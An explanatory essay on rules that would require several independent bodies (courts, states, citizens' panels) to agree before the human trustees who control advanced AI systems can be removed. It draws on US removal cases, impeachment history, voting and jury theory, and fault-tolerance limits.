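# Removing AI trustees by agreement of several independent bodies

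## What is a multi-key removal design, and why consider one for AI trustees?

A multi-key removal design is a rule that an officeholder can be removed only if several separate bodies each agree. National constitutions have long used such rules to protect presidents and judges, and owners of digital assets use a software version to protect money. In AI, such a rule would govern the dismissal of trustees, the people who control very capable AI systems for the benefit of others.

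Suppose a board of seven controls such a system, under a charter that directs it to act for all humanity. Several governments accuse the board of steering the system's benefits towards one country. The board answers that its accusers want the system for themselves. Either claim could be true, and most people cannot check. There must be a way to dismiss the board if the accusation is right and to stop the dismissal if it is wrong.

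This board is an *AI trustee*, a person or board that holds control of advanced AI, or of those who build it, for the benefit of others. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation already partly fit this description. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a larger version, a single international facility with a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Whoever ran it would be a trustee for nearly everyone.

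### The problem of the single remover

The simplest rule gives one body the power to dismiss the trustee, but a power to dismiss tends to work as a power to command. The US Supreme Court relied on this point in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a case about the Comptroller General, who heads the federal audit office. The President appointed this officer, but Congress could dismiss him by joint resolution for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. In 1985 Congress also gave him the task of setting automatic budget cuts, which the President would then have to carry out. The Court struck this down because an officer whom Congress alone could dismiss was in practice under Congress's control. It adopted a lower court's remark that an officer must "fear" and "obey" the authority that can remove him, whoever appointed him. Congress had not used its removal power in more than sixty years, but this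 made no difference to the majority, since an officer who wants to keep his post will try to please whoever can dismiss him.

Justice Byron White dissented, partly over what counts as a second consent, which matters for multi-key rules. He argued that Congress did not hold the power alone, because a joint resolution needs the President's signature as well as the votes of both houses, and that the President's share in it made subservience to Congress very unlikely. The majority answered in a footnote that two thirds of each house could override a veto. If one body can overrule another's refusal, even when doing so is politically difficult, the refusal only delays a removal. White also pointed out that Congress could cut the officer's salary, staff or funds, or abolish the post. An AI trustee would face similar pressures, and a removal rule does not restrain whoever controls the trustee's money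 or computing power.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) sets out a serious case for a single remover. The Court held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection, whenever he chooses. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion rested partly on James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which officers depend on the President and the President on the community. Roberts also cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive tends to hide faults and destroy responsibility. Hamilton's worry also applies to removal, because when five bodies share the power to dismiss, each can blame the other four if a bad trustee stays in office.

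But Madison's chain must end with voters, and a trustee for all humanity has none. Citizens can vote out a president, and the beneficiaries of an ordinary private trust can go to court. Humanity as a whole has no assembly through which to do either. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the Trust as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of a particular set of beneficiaries. The company and stockholders with large, long-standing holdings have the power to enforce it.

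Someone therefore has to act in the beneficiaries' place, and every candidate represents only some of them. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) published an argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would transform societies that a company board cannot adequately represent. Governments and national courts have a similar limitation, since a government answers to its own citizens and a national court applies the law of one country. If either alone could dismiss the trustee, the trustee would always have a reason to favour the people that body represents over the rest of humanity.

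### Keys, thresholds and defaults

A multi-key rule divides the power to remove an AI trustee among several independent bodies. Each body whose consent counts towards a removal is a *key-holder*, and its formal consent is a *key*. The key-holders might be courts, groups of states, or citizens' panels, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot to study a question and decide it. The *threshold* is the number of keys needed for a removal. A rule that requires k keys from n key-holders is written "k of n", so under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the five key-holders can dismiss the trustee.

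The *blocking number* is the smallest number of key-holders whose refusal or silence stops a removal. If k of n key-holders must agree, it equals n − k + 1. It is three under a 3-of-5 rule, two under a 4-of-5 rule, and one under a 5-of-5 rule, where a single body can keep the trustee in office.

Silence counts because a key-holder may fail to act for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as a vacancy or a slow procedure. The *default* is what then happens to the trustee and the trustee's powers. In most offices the holder carries on, but a charter could instead let the term run out or narrow the trustee's powers while a case is open. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how every station reports in turn before a rocket launch, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. The rocket is fairly safe on the ground, but under a 5-of-5 removal rule with the usual default,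 one refusal leaves an accused trustee running a powerful AI system.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also define institutional control as identifiable people having the information, authority, independence and time to decide that a system should stop. A key gives its holder only the authority. A citizens' panel with a vote but no access to the trustee's records could not use its key well, and neither could a court that needed three years to reach judgment.

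### Three rules that are easy to confuse

A *supermajority* is a required share of votes above one half, counted inside a single body. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) reports that a supermajority of the core maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building AI models, can remove the lead maintainer. This rule guards against a narrow or temporary majority. It offers less protection against pressure on the whole body at once, because all the voters sit in the same institution.

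A rule requiring agreement across bodies counts institutions, each of which decides by its own procedure. Such a rule can be easier to satisfy than a supermajority rule in a single assembly. In an assembly of 99 people with a two-thirds rule, 66 must vote for removal. If the same people are divided into three panels of 33, each panel decides by simple majority, and two panels must agree, then 34 votes can be enough, with 17 in each of two panels. Any advantage of the panels has to come from their separateness. Dividing the assembly makes it easier to scheme against a trustee unless the panels have different members, funders and sources of information, so that a schemer must win over two of them separately.

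In a sequence, one body accuses and another judges. Both must act, so the threshold is 2 of 2, but unlike in a plain count of keys, the order also matters. The judging body cannot open a case on its own, so it can rule only if the accuser brings a charge.

### Removal for cause and removal at will

Rules also differ in what the removing body has to establish. Removal *at will* needs no reason, while removal *for cause* needs one from a list fixed in advance and usually a procedure for showing that it applies. The Federal Trade Commission's statute allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 President Trump dismissed two commissioners without alleging any of these, saying instead that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future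 of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) records that the Supreme Court, by six votes to three, found the protection unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 precedent that supported it.

In a separate ruling on a Federal Reserve governor, the Court went the other way on narrower grounds. The President had dismissed her for cause, but the Court found that the administration had not let her argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. When removal requires a reason, the person accused can insist on a hearing about that reason.

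The protection a list of causes provides depends on its wording and on who applies it. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Madison opposed "maladministration" as a ground for impeachment because so vague a term would let the Senate remove officers at will. The Supreme Court majority in *Bowsher* thought Congress could interpret "inefficiency" and "neglect of duty" just as broadly. Justice White, dissenting, expected a hearing and later court review to hold Congress to the listed causes. Madison's objection would also apply to a charter that let key-holders dismiss an AI trustee for "acting against the interests of humanity", since nearly any disputed decision could fit that phrase.

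### The three models

In US federal impeachment, the House of Representatives accuses an officer by simple majority, and the Senate then tries the case. Conviction requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present and removes the officer. The permitted grounds are treason, bribery and "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors".

Amending the US Constitution takes agreement across levels of government. Two thirds of each house of Congress propose an amendment, or two thirds of the state legislatures ask for a convention that can propose one. Three quarters of the states must then ratify it.

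Multi-signature custody protects digital assets such as bitcoin. The owner creates n secret cryptographic keys and places them with different people or devices. A payment goes through only with valid signatures from k of the keys.

### Capture and deadlock

All such rules are vulnerable to *capture*, in which someone controls the decision of a key-holder who ought to be independent of them. An outsider who wants the trustee gone, such as a government hoping to install a friendlier board, may use capture to bring about a *wrongful removal*, the removal of a trustee who was doing the job faithfully. The captor may also be a trustee who wants to stay. If a trustee who should have been removed stays in office this way, the result is *wrongful retention*.

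An outsider trying to remove the trustee must capture enough key-holders to meet the threshold, while a trustee trying to stay needs only enough to block removal. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the outsider needs four and the trustee needs two. Raising the threshold makes capture harder for the outsider but easier for the trustee, so choosing a threshold requires some view of which is more dangerous. An AI trustee may be unusually good at capturing key-holders, since it can offer them access to the system it controls or use that system to persuade them.

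*Deadlock* occurs when removal is warranted but the key-holders cannot reach the threshold. It can result from capture, honest disagreement or inertia. Under the usual default, deadlock leads to wrongful retention.

Both dangers grow worse when a single event or influence, called a *common cause*, can make several key-holders fail at once. For example, one government might fund two of the bodies, or a forged document might deceive them all. Five key-holders open to the same influence may protect a trustee or the public little better than one would.

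### What has anyone proposed for AI?

Most published work on shared control of AI applies multi-key controls to the machine, not to the people in charge of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests dividing the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, much as some locks require more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes ways to require every party's agreement before a model can be trained or run, for example by splitting its parameters among them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers encrypting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, until several parties jointly authorise their release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a proposal to execute instructions only after several parties have signed them cryptographically.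 Schemes like these could limit the damage a faithless trustee does, but they would leave that trustee in the job, and a party could also obstruct a faithful trustee by withholding its consent.

Plans for international AI bodies come closer to a multi-key design because they specify who appoints whom. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) creates an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China. The Council appoints a Director-General, and all its proactive decisions need consensus. If dismissing the Director-General counts as a proactive decision, both governments would at first have to agree to it (a 2-of-2 rule), so either could keep that person in office by refusing.

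Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to proposing a multi-key rule. It is a research note that describes itself as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. It sketches an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation, with nine founding states. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and, separately, the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). Six founders would also have to agree before anyone could decrypt the project's model weights. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres to guard against an American takeover of the project.

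The safeguard is weaker than it looks. The draft treaty in the note's appendix keeps the two-thirds share of votes but drops the separate count of founders, which leaves a supermajority within one body instead of a rule that spans several. Companies may buy up to 23% of the total equity, but they get no votes for it. If they bought the full 23% and the count excluded it, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just enough to carry a major decision alone. The note's lists of major decisions cover matters such as deployment and the release of model weights, but they do not mention dismissing the people who run the project. Dismissal would presumably require only a simple majority, which the United States has from the start, so it could remove them alone.

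All the key-holders in Forethought's plan are states. No known published proposal gives states, courts and citizens' panels each a key over the removal of an AI trustee. For now, the case for that combination rests on theory and on analogy with institutions designed for other purposes.

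## How many keys should a removal need?

Raising the threshold k hinders an outsider but helps a trustee who wants to stay. If the trustee controls m of the n key-holders, the accusers have only n − m left and cannot remove the trustee when n − m is less than k. The blocking number, the smallest m that prevents removal, is therefore n − k + 1, which falls by one each time k rises by one.

| Rule | Key-holders an outsider must win | Key-holders the trustee must hold |
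|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two figures in each row add up to n + 1, so if the number of key-holders stays the same, each extra key the outsider needs means the trustee needs one fewer.

Only a larger set of key-holders makes it harder both to force a removal and to block one by capturing key-holders. Moving from 2 of 3 keys to 3 of 5, for example, raises the number that must be captured for either from two to three. In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016) argued that a committee can be worth enlarging even with members who bring no new information, because each one raises the cost of capture. In their model, the best committee is larger when outsiders have more at stake in its decision, and they would have more at stake in few decisions than in who controls advanced AI.

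### Mistakes by honest bodies

Key-holders whom nobody has captured still make mistakes. Suppose that three bodies judge a trustee independently. Each backs removal with probability 0.8 if the trustee is bad and 0.1 if the trustee is good. (Real bodies may share information or funders, in which case the figures below are too favourable.)

Under a 1-of-3 rule, the trustee stays in place only if all three bodies refuse to remove it. For a bad trustee, the chance of this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the chance of removal is 0.992. For a good trustee, the chance of removal is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

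Under a 3 of 3 rule, all the bodies must agree, so they remove a bad trustee with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a good one with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, removal follows if exactly two bodies agree or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of removing a bad trustee is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.512 = 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896. The chance of removing a good trustee is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

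How the rules compare also depends on what share of the trustees who face a vote are bad. The last two columns of this table assume 100 bad trustees and 900 good ones in every 1,000.

| Rule | Chance of removing a bad trustee | Chance of removing a good trustee | Wrongful retentions per 1,000 | Wrongful removals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.992 | 0.271 | 0.8 | 243.9 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.896 | 0.028 | 10.4 | 25.2 |
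| 3 of 3 | 0.512 | 0.001 | 48.8 | 0.9 |

Compared with 3 of 3, the 2-of-3 rule avoids 38.4 wrongful retentions but causes 24.3 more wrongful removals. It is the better rule if one wrongful retention does more than about 0.63 times (24.3 ÷ 38.4) as much harm as one wrongful removal. By the same method, 1 of 3 beats 2 of 3 only if a wrongful retention does at least about 23 times as much harm as a wrongful removal.

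The 2 of 3 and 3 of 3 rules give different results only when exactly two bodies turn their keys. Of 1,000 trustees, 38.4 bad ones and 24.3 good ones would be in that position, so a trustee with exactly two keys turned against them has a 61% chance of being bad. Someone who prefers 3 of 3 has to be willing to keep such a trustee in office.

The answer depends heavily on the share of bad trustees. If only one in a hundred is bad, the break-even figure rises from 0.63 to about 7, because there are many more good trustees for the bodies to misjudge. If the two errors are equally harmful, requiring 2 of 3 keys is better than requiring all 3 as long as more than about one in fifteen of the trustees facing a vote is bad.

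Adding key-holders helps here too. With five bodies of the same accuracy, a 3-of-5 rule removes a bad trustee with probability 0.942 and a good one with probability 0.009, both better than under 2 of 3. A 4-of-5 rule lowers these probabilities to 0.737 and 0.0005. A 5-of-5 rule removes a bad trustee with probability only 0.328, so about two-thirds of bad trustees would stay in place even when all five bodies are honest and fairly accurate.

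Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the general case for organisations that accept or reject projects, and their results apply directly if a proposed removal is treated as the project. The best threshold rises when few accused trustees are guilty or wrongful removals do great harm. It also rises with the number of members, but by less than one vote for each member added. A simple majority is best when members are as likely to reject a justified removal as to approve a wrongful one, and carrying out a proposed removal picked at random would on average do as much good as harm.

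The example above differs from that balanced case in two ways. Each body is more likely to spare a bad trustee (0.2) than to condemn a good one (0.1), which favours a lower threshold, but bad trustees are scarce, which favours a higher one. If the two errors are equally harmful, a majority is still the best threshold with either three or five bodies.

### Which error is worse when the trustee controls advanced AI?

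In most offices, there is a good argument that wrongful removal is the worse error. Accusers who fail can try again, whereas people rarely reinstate an officer they have dismissed. Repeated attempts are also more likely to succeed when the threshold is low. If opponents of a good trustee could force ten independent votes, their chance of succeeding at least once would be about 25% under a 2-of-3 rule, but only about 1% under a 3-of-3 rule.

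That argument assumes that a bad trustee is no harder to remove next year than today, which may not hold for someone who runs a very capable AI system. They could use that time to win over key-holders, hide records or make the system's other users dependent on the trustee's goodwill. Suppose this lowers each body's chance of backing removal from 0.8 to 0.5. A second attempt then succeeds with probability 0.125 if all three bodies must agree, and 0.5 if two are enough. Some of what a bad trustee does in the meantime may also be impossible to undo.

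A wrongful removal can be as permanent as a wrongful retention, depending on who fills the vacancy. If the successor comes from a list fixed when the charter was written, or from the same careful selection as the previous trustee, the public loses a good trustee and probably gets another. The harm is disruption and perhaps some fear among later trustees of offending the key-holders. But if the outsider who engineered the removal also picks the successor, the public gets a bad trustee whom the removal rule then protects. This does at least as much harm as a wrongful retention.

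If those who vote for removal can't choose the successor, removing a good trustee does less harm and is less tempting, so a lower threshold is safer. The safe threshold also depends on who controls accusations. The relevant share of bad trustees is the share among those who face a vote, and hostile governments could drive it far below one in ten if they could easily bring charges.

The case for a threshold near a majority looks fairly strong if succession is neutral and there is some filter on accusations. Wrongful retention then probably does more harm than wrongful removal, which puts the ratio of the first harm to the second well above the break-even figure of 0.63. Without those two conditions the case is much weaker, and nobody has data on AI trustees to estimate either the harms or the share of trustees who are bad.

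### The price of agreement

Reaching agreement also takes time and bargaining, which the probabilities above leave out. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this central to their theory of voting rules in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions the group will face. That person expects *external costs*, the harm from decisions others make against the person's wishes. These fall as more people must agree, and they vanish at unanimity, because anyone can then veto a decision that would hurt them. The person also expects *decision costs*, the time and effort of securing agreement, which rise as more people must agree. The best rule has the smallest total of the two.

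The time and effort needed to reach agreement rise most steeply near unanimity. If a group can act without any one member, a member who asks too much gets nothing, because the others can turn to someone else. If everyone must consent, each member can block the decision, and the most stubborn do best. Under a 3-of-5 removal rule, accusers who meet an unreasonable demand from one key-holder can approach another. Under a 5-of-5 rule they have no alternative, so a government holding one key could ask for a say over the successor, or for privileged access to the AI system, in exchange for its consent.

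Buchanan and Tullock count bargains that people fail to reach as decision costs, so wrongful retention caused by hold-outs belongs in their total. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they describe decision costs as the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity. The three-body example gives another reason to accept less, because requiring 3 of 3 blocks nearly half of the warranted removals even without bargaining, as honest bodies sometimes get the facts wrong.

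Their theory does favour near-unanimity for decisions that could take away rights people already hold. They give the example of a zoning board that may need the consent of almost all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot. This is a poor argument for giving trustees similar protection, because a landowner holds land for personal benefit, while a trustee holds power on behalf of others. Those beneficiaries stand to lose from an unwarranted veto of a removal as well as from an unwarranted dismissal.

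Whether the bodies act at the same time or in sequence also affects how much reviewing they do. Sah and Stiglitz compare a committee, in which every member examines every project at once, with two sequential arrangements. In a *hierarchy*, each level examines only the projects that the level below has approved, and a project goes ahead only if the top level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, a unit that rejects a project passes it to the next, and the project goes ahead as soon as any unit accepts it. A hierarchy of three bodies accepts the same cases as a 3-of-3 committee, and a polyarchy of three accepts the same cases as a 1-of-3 committee.

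The hierarchy requires much less work. With the probabilities used above and one bad trustee in ten, the lowest body would dismiss most cases, so an average of 1.24 bodies would examine each one instead of three. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewing in sequence causes delay, and that a hierarchy delays an accepted project the longest. In a removal, this delay falls entirely on the cases in which every body finds against the trustee, who keeps control of the system in the meantime.

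### Do key-holders vote on what they find?

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for collective judgement in 1785. If the members of a group judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time with three members and 68% with five. But when each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right only about 32% of the time, so adding badly informed key-holders makes the group's decisions less accurate.

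Condorcet's theorem assumes that members vote on their own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found that when jurors also consider when their vote would decide the verdict, a unanimity rule can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant can also grow with the size of the jury.

If all three bodies above must agree to a removal, one body's key changes the outcome only if the other two have turned theirs. Suppose a court finds in the trustee's favour and considers the case in which the other two bodies found against the trustee. Before any evidence, the odds are 9 to 1 that the trustee is good. Each adverse finding multiplies the odds of a bad trustee by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so two multiply them by 64. The court's own favourable finding multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. The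 odds that the trustee is bad are then 64 × 0.22 ÷ 9, or about 1.6 to 1. A court that thinks removing a good trustee is as bad as keeping a bad one should therefore turn its key despite its own finding.

If every body always turned its key against its own evidence, the keys would carry no information and the calculation would no longer hold. In equilibrium, where no body gains by changing its behaviour alone, each does this only some of the time. In this example, a body whose evidence points against removal still turns its key about 3% of the time. This raises the chance of removing a good trustee from 0.1% to 0.2%, still far below the 2.8% under the 2-of-3 rule.

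The effect is much larger when there are more voters and each is less accurate. Suppose each juror's private evidence is right 70% of the time, half of all defendants are guilty, and convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. With three jurors, a unanimity rule leads those with evidence of innocence to vote guilty 31% of the time, and the jury convicts 14% of innocent defendants, compared with 22% under majority rule. With six jurors under the unanimity rule, those with evidence of innocence vote guilty 65% of the time, and the jury convicts 19% of innocent defendants and acquits about 48% of guilty ones. If four of the six votes are enough to convict, those error rates fall to 7% and about 26%.

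Ten years earlier, Sah and Stiglitz had reached the more reassuring conclusion that members would follow their own evidence whatever the threshold. But they compared only ways of voting that depend on the evidence, which left out the jurors who produce Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result by voting guilty regardless.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory. They varied the size of the jury (three or six), the votes needed for conviction (a majority or all of them) and whether the jurors could deliberate. Much as the theory predicts, a large fraction of jurors under the unanimity rule voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence. But contrary to the theory, unanimous juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries.

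Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes err. Suppose that each of the six jurors in the example above votes the opposite of what they intend one time in five, and that nobody adjusts for this. The unanimous jury then convicts about 8% of innocent defendants instead of 19%, while under majority rule the figure rises from 7% to about 15%. Unanimity thus protects the innocent partly because one mistaken vote to acquit can block a conviction, and it protects the guilty in the same way.

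Later work has narrowed the original result further. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. It identifies general conditions under which jurors vote sincerely, and shows that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compares juries that vote all at once with juries that vote in sequence. People behaved significantly differently in the two settings, even though theorists had shown that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's odd predictions should hold in both.

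Like Coughlan's jurors, key-holders in a removal can publish their findings and read one another's. Unlike a hung jury in his model, however, a failed removal usually has the same effect as an acquittal, leaving the trustee in post unless the charter allows a fresh case. The argument about strategic voting also assumes that key-holders share an aim and care only about the final outcome. But a court that has to justify its judgment from the evidence before it has little room to vote against its own findings, and a government may have motives unrelated to the evidence. Strategic voting is therefore a reason for caution about unanimity, but hold-outs and honest error are stronger reasons against it.

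Unanimous agreement may also be less convincing than it looks. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases before 23 or 71 judges. If every judge voted to convict, the accused went free. In Dewan's model, someone who wants a conviction may have captured the whole court, and a captured court always convicts unanimously. A single dissent shows that the judges were free to disagree, so a near-unanimous vote can be stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous one.

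In the model's three-body example, if the chance that an outsider controls all three bodies exceeds about 3.6%, two keys out of three are better evidence against a trustee than three out of three. Even so, the Sanhedrin's rule, which acquits when the vote to convict is unanimous, would suit a small group badly. Three honest bodies would all vote to remove a bad trustee about half the time, and the rule would then keep that trustee in office. A trustee who controlled one body could even have it vote for removal to make the vote unanimous and win acquittal. Honest judges on a bench of 23 are rarely unanimous, so the rule would cause far fewer wrongful acquittals there.

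### Corrupted bodies and rival successors

Probabilities describe honest error well, but they poorly describe an adversary who chooses which bodies to corrupt. For that problem, computer scientists ask how many participants a system needs if up to f of them may behave in the worst possible way and no one knows which ones.

For a yes-or-no removal there are two requirements. The f corrupted bodies must not be able to remove a good trustee by themselves, so the threshold must be higher than f:

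k ≥ f + 1

The honest bodies must also be able to remove a bad trustee without any help from the corrupted ones. There are n − f honest bodies, so:

k ≤ n − f

If up to f of the n bodies may be corrupted, a removal should need at least f + 1 keys, so that those bodies cannot remove a trustee on their own, and at most n − f, so that they cannot block a removal. Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which gives **n ≥ 2f + 1**. Three bodies can tolerate one corrupted member with a 2-of-3 rule, and five can tolerate two with a 3-of-5 rule. Higher thresholds make wrongful removals harder but justified ones easier to block. A 5-of-5 rule stops an outsider who has bribed four key-holders from removing the trustee, but it lets the trustee block its own removal by bribing one. The derivation assumes that all the honest bodies reach the right answer, so a cautious designer would want more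 bodies than the minimum.

Choosing a successor is harder, because a corrupt body can tell different audiences that it supports different people. Suppose a new trustee needs recognition from two of three bodies. Body A recognises Xu and body B recognises Young. Body C, which is corrupt, sends a signed recognition of Xu to the engineers who run the data centres and a signed recognition of Young to the company's bank. Xu and Young can now each show two valid recognitions, so both have a formally sound claim to the same AI system.

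To rule this out, any two groups of k bodies must have an honest body in common, since an honest body recognises only one successor. Two groups of k drawn from n bodies share at least 2k − n members. Up to f of those may be corrupt, so the overlap has to be larger than f:

2k − n ≥ f + 1

The honest bodies must still be able to install a successor when the corrupted ones stay silent, so k can be at most n − f. Substituting k = n − f into the condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to **n ≥ 3f + 1**. Tolerating one corrupted body therefore requires four bodies and a 3-of-4 rule, and tolerating two requires seven bodies and a 5-of-7 rule. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved a limit of the same form for computer networks in 1980.

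The stricter limit does not apply to removal because a removal has no rival version. Anyone who holds k valid consents can show them to everyone else, and a corrupted body that has signed a consent cannot cancel it by telling someone else that it refused. With five key-holders, a charter could therefore require 3 of 5 consents for removal and tolerate two corrupted bodies. For recognising a successor, it would need 4 of 5 and could tolerate only one.

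A charter can avoid the stricter limit by preventing any body from recognising two people. It can require each body to enter a single choice in one public register that the data centres, banks and courts all treat as decisive. Any majority is then enough to decide the matter, but the risk moves to whoever keeps the register. Naming the successor in advance is even simpler, because the key-holders then decide only on the removal.

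None of this guarantees a successor. If the honest bodies split between candidates, no candidate reaches the threshold, and the default determines who controls the system in the meantime.

### The objection that high thresholds favour whoever is in place

Under a 4-of-5 rule, two bodies that want to keep the trustee can block three that want to remove it. Political theorists have long debated the same feature of supermajority rules within a single assembly. Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, notes that people who lose under such rules often complain of an excessive bias towards the status quo. Supermajority rules began as a milder alternative to unanimity, which let one mistaken or self-interested member block everything, but they still let a minority block a majority.

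The most formal version of the objection comes from a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952. He showed that for a choice between two options, only majority rule meets four conditions. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* singles out two of them, anonymity and neutrality. *Anonymity* requires the rule to treat all voters identically. *Neutrality* requires it to treat both outcomes identically, so that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. Supermajority rules satisfy anonymity but break neutrality, because one outcome needs fewer votes to win. Among the rules tabulated at the start, only 2 of 3 and 3 of 5 are neutral between removing and keeping the trustee.

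A defender can reply that neutrality is the wrong standard for a removal. One mistake may do more harm than the other, and good trustees may far outnumber bad ones, in which case the best threshold in Sah and Stiglitz's model is above a majority. This reply is sound when there is reason to believe those things about the trustee in question. But the threshold is the same whoever holds the office, so it gives equal protection to someone who obtained the post by fraud.

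*When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that rules restraining majorities have often benefited powerful groups, including slaveholders and later the defenders of racial segregation in the American South, even though such rules often have a reputation for protecting the weak. Many of them date from transitions in which a departing elite wanted insurance against the voters. Majority rule may even serve minorities better, because majorities are unstable and today's losers can hope to break one up. An AI company that chooses its own trustees and writes their removal terms is much like the departing elite, and has a strong incentive to set the threshold high.

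The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue that supermajority rules produce better constitutions. A provision that needs broad support has to appeal beyond one party, and people who know it will be hard to repeal have a reason to think about the long term. Because this argument concerns how provisions are adopted as well as how they are repealed, it supports a high removal threshold for a trustee whom a similarly broad group appointed. If a company's founders alone picked the trustee, a 4-of-5 removal rule would entrench a choice that never needed broad support.

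Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff offered a different defence in 1988. With three or more options, majority voting can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They showed that if voters' preferences are similar enough in a particular mathematical sense, requiring about 64% of the vote prevents such cycles and ensures that at least one option is unbeatable. This matters little for removal, because a choice between two options cannot cycle. It is more relevant to choosing a successor from several candidates, though the theorem concerns large electorates with a smooth spread of opinion, not five institutions.

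Schwartzberg accepts some protection for existing arrangements. In an interview with the student publication CMC Forum, she said a status-quo bias is important for certain constitutional fundamentals and suggested different thresholds for different kinds of norm. Her preferred alternative, "complex majoritarianism", slows majorities down without letting minorities defeat them. For example, a legislature might have to pass a constitutional amendment twice, some time apart, before ratification. The law professor Posner objected in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many* that this too favours the status quo, and that she had conceded the point she set out to attack.

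Posner is right that a second vote favours the incumbent, but it may block fewer justified removals than a higher threshold would. Suppose five key-holders, with the accuracy assumed above, must approve a removal twice by 3 of 5. If the two rounds were fully independent, they would remove a bad trustee with probability 0.89 and a good one with probability 0.00007. Both figures are better than the 0.74 and 0.0005 from a single 4-of-5 vote. In practice the same bodies would see much the same evidence, so the gain would be smaller, and if they simply repeated their first vote there would be none. A second vote is worth having only if something can change in between, such as a fresh investigation or new members on a citizens' panel. It also gives the accused trustee more time in control of the system.

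## What does the record of impeachment show?

Removal by impeachment requires one body to accuse the official and then a second body to convict. Several countries have used such rules against presidents, so there is some evidence of how these bodies behave when the accused is powerful and fights back.

### Why Hamilton preferred the Senate to a court

The framers of the US Constitution took the division between accuser and judge from Britain, where the House of Commons accused and the House of Lords judged. Many critics objected to making the Senate the judge, and Alexander Hamilton answered them in two newspaper essays in March 1788. In *Federalist No. 65* he argued that impeachable offences are political, because they injure society as a whole, and that a trial will therefore split the community into friends and enemies of the accused. He thought the greatest danger was a verdict that followed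 "the comparative strength of parties" instead of the evidence. He wanted a judge with enough standing to stay impartial between the accused and the people's representatives.

Hamilton doubted that the Supreme Court had the standing to try impeachments. Its judges might lack the courage to acquit someone whom the people's representatives had accused, and if they did acquit, the public might not accept it. He also thought that a court of impeachment needs many members, because political offences can't be defined as strictly as ordinary crimes, and it is unsafe to give a few judges such wide discretion. An officer removed by impeachment could also still face a criminal trial, and if the same judges heard both cases, a mistake in the first would probably carry over into the second. The same problem would arise if a court whose agreement was needed to remove an AI trustee also heard lawsuits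 about the trustee's conduct.

Hamilton also considered a special court drawn from outside the government, but objected that it would be expensive and slow. He argued that delay would hurt an innocent officer and give a guilty one time for "intrigue and corruption".

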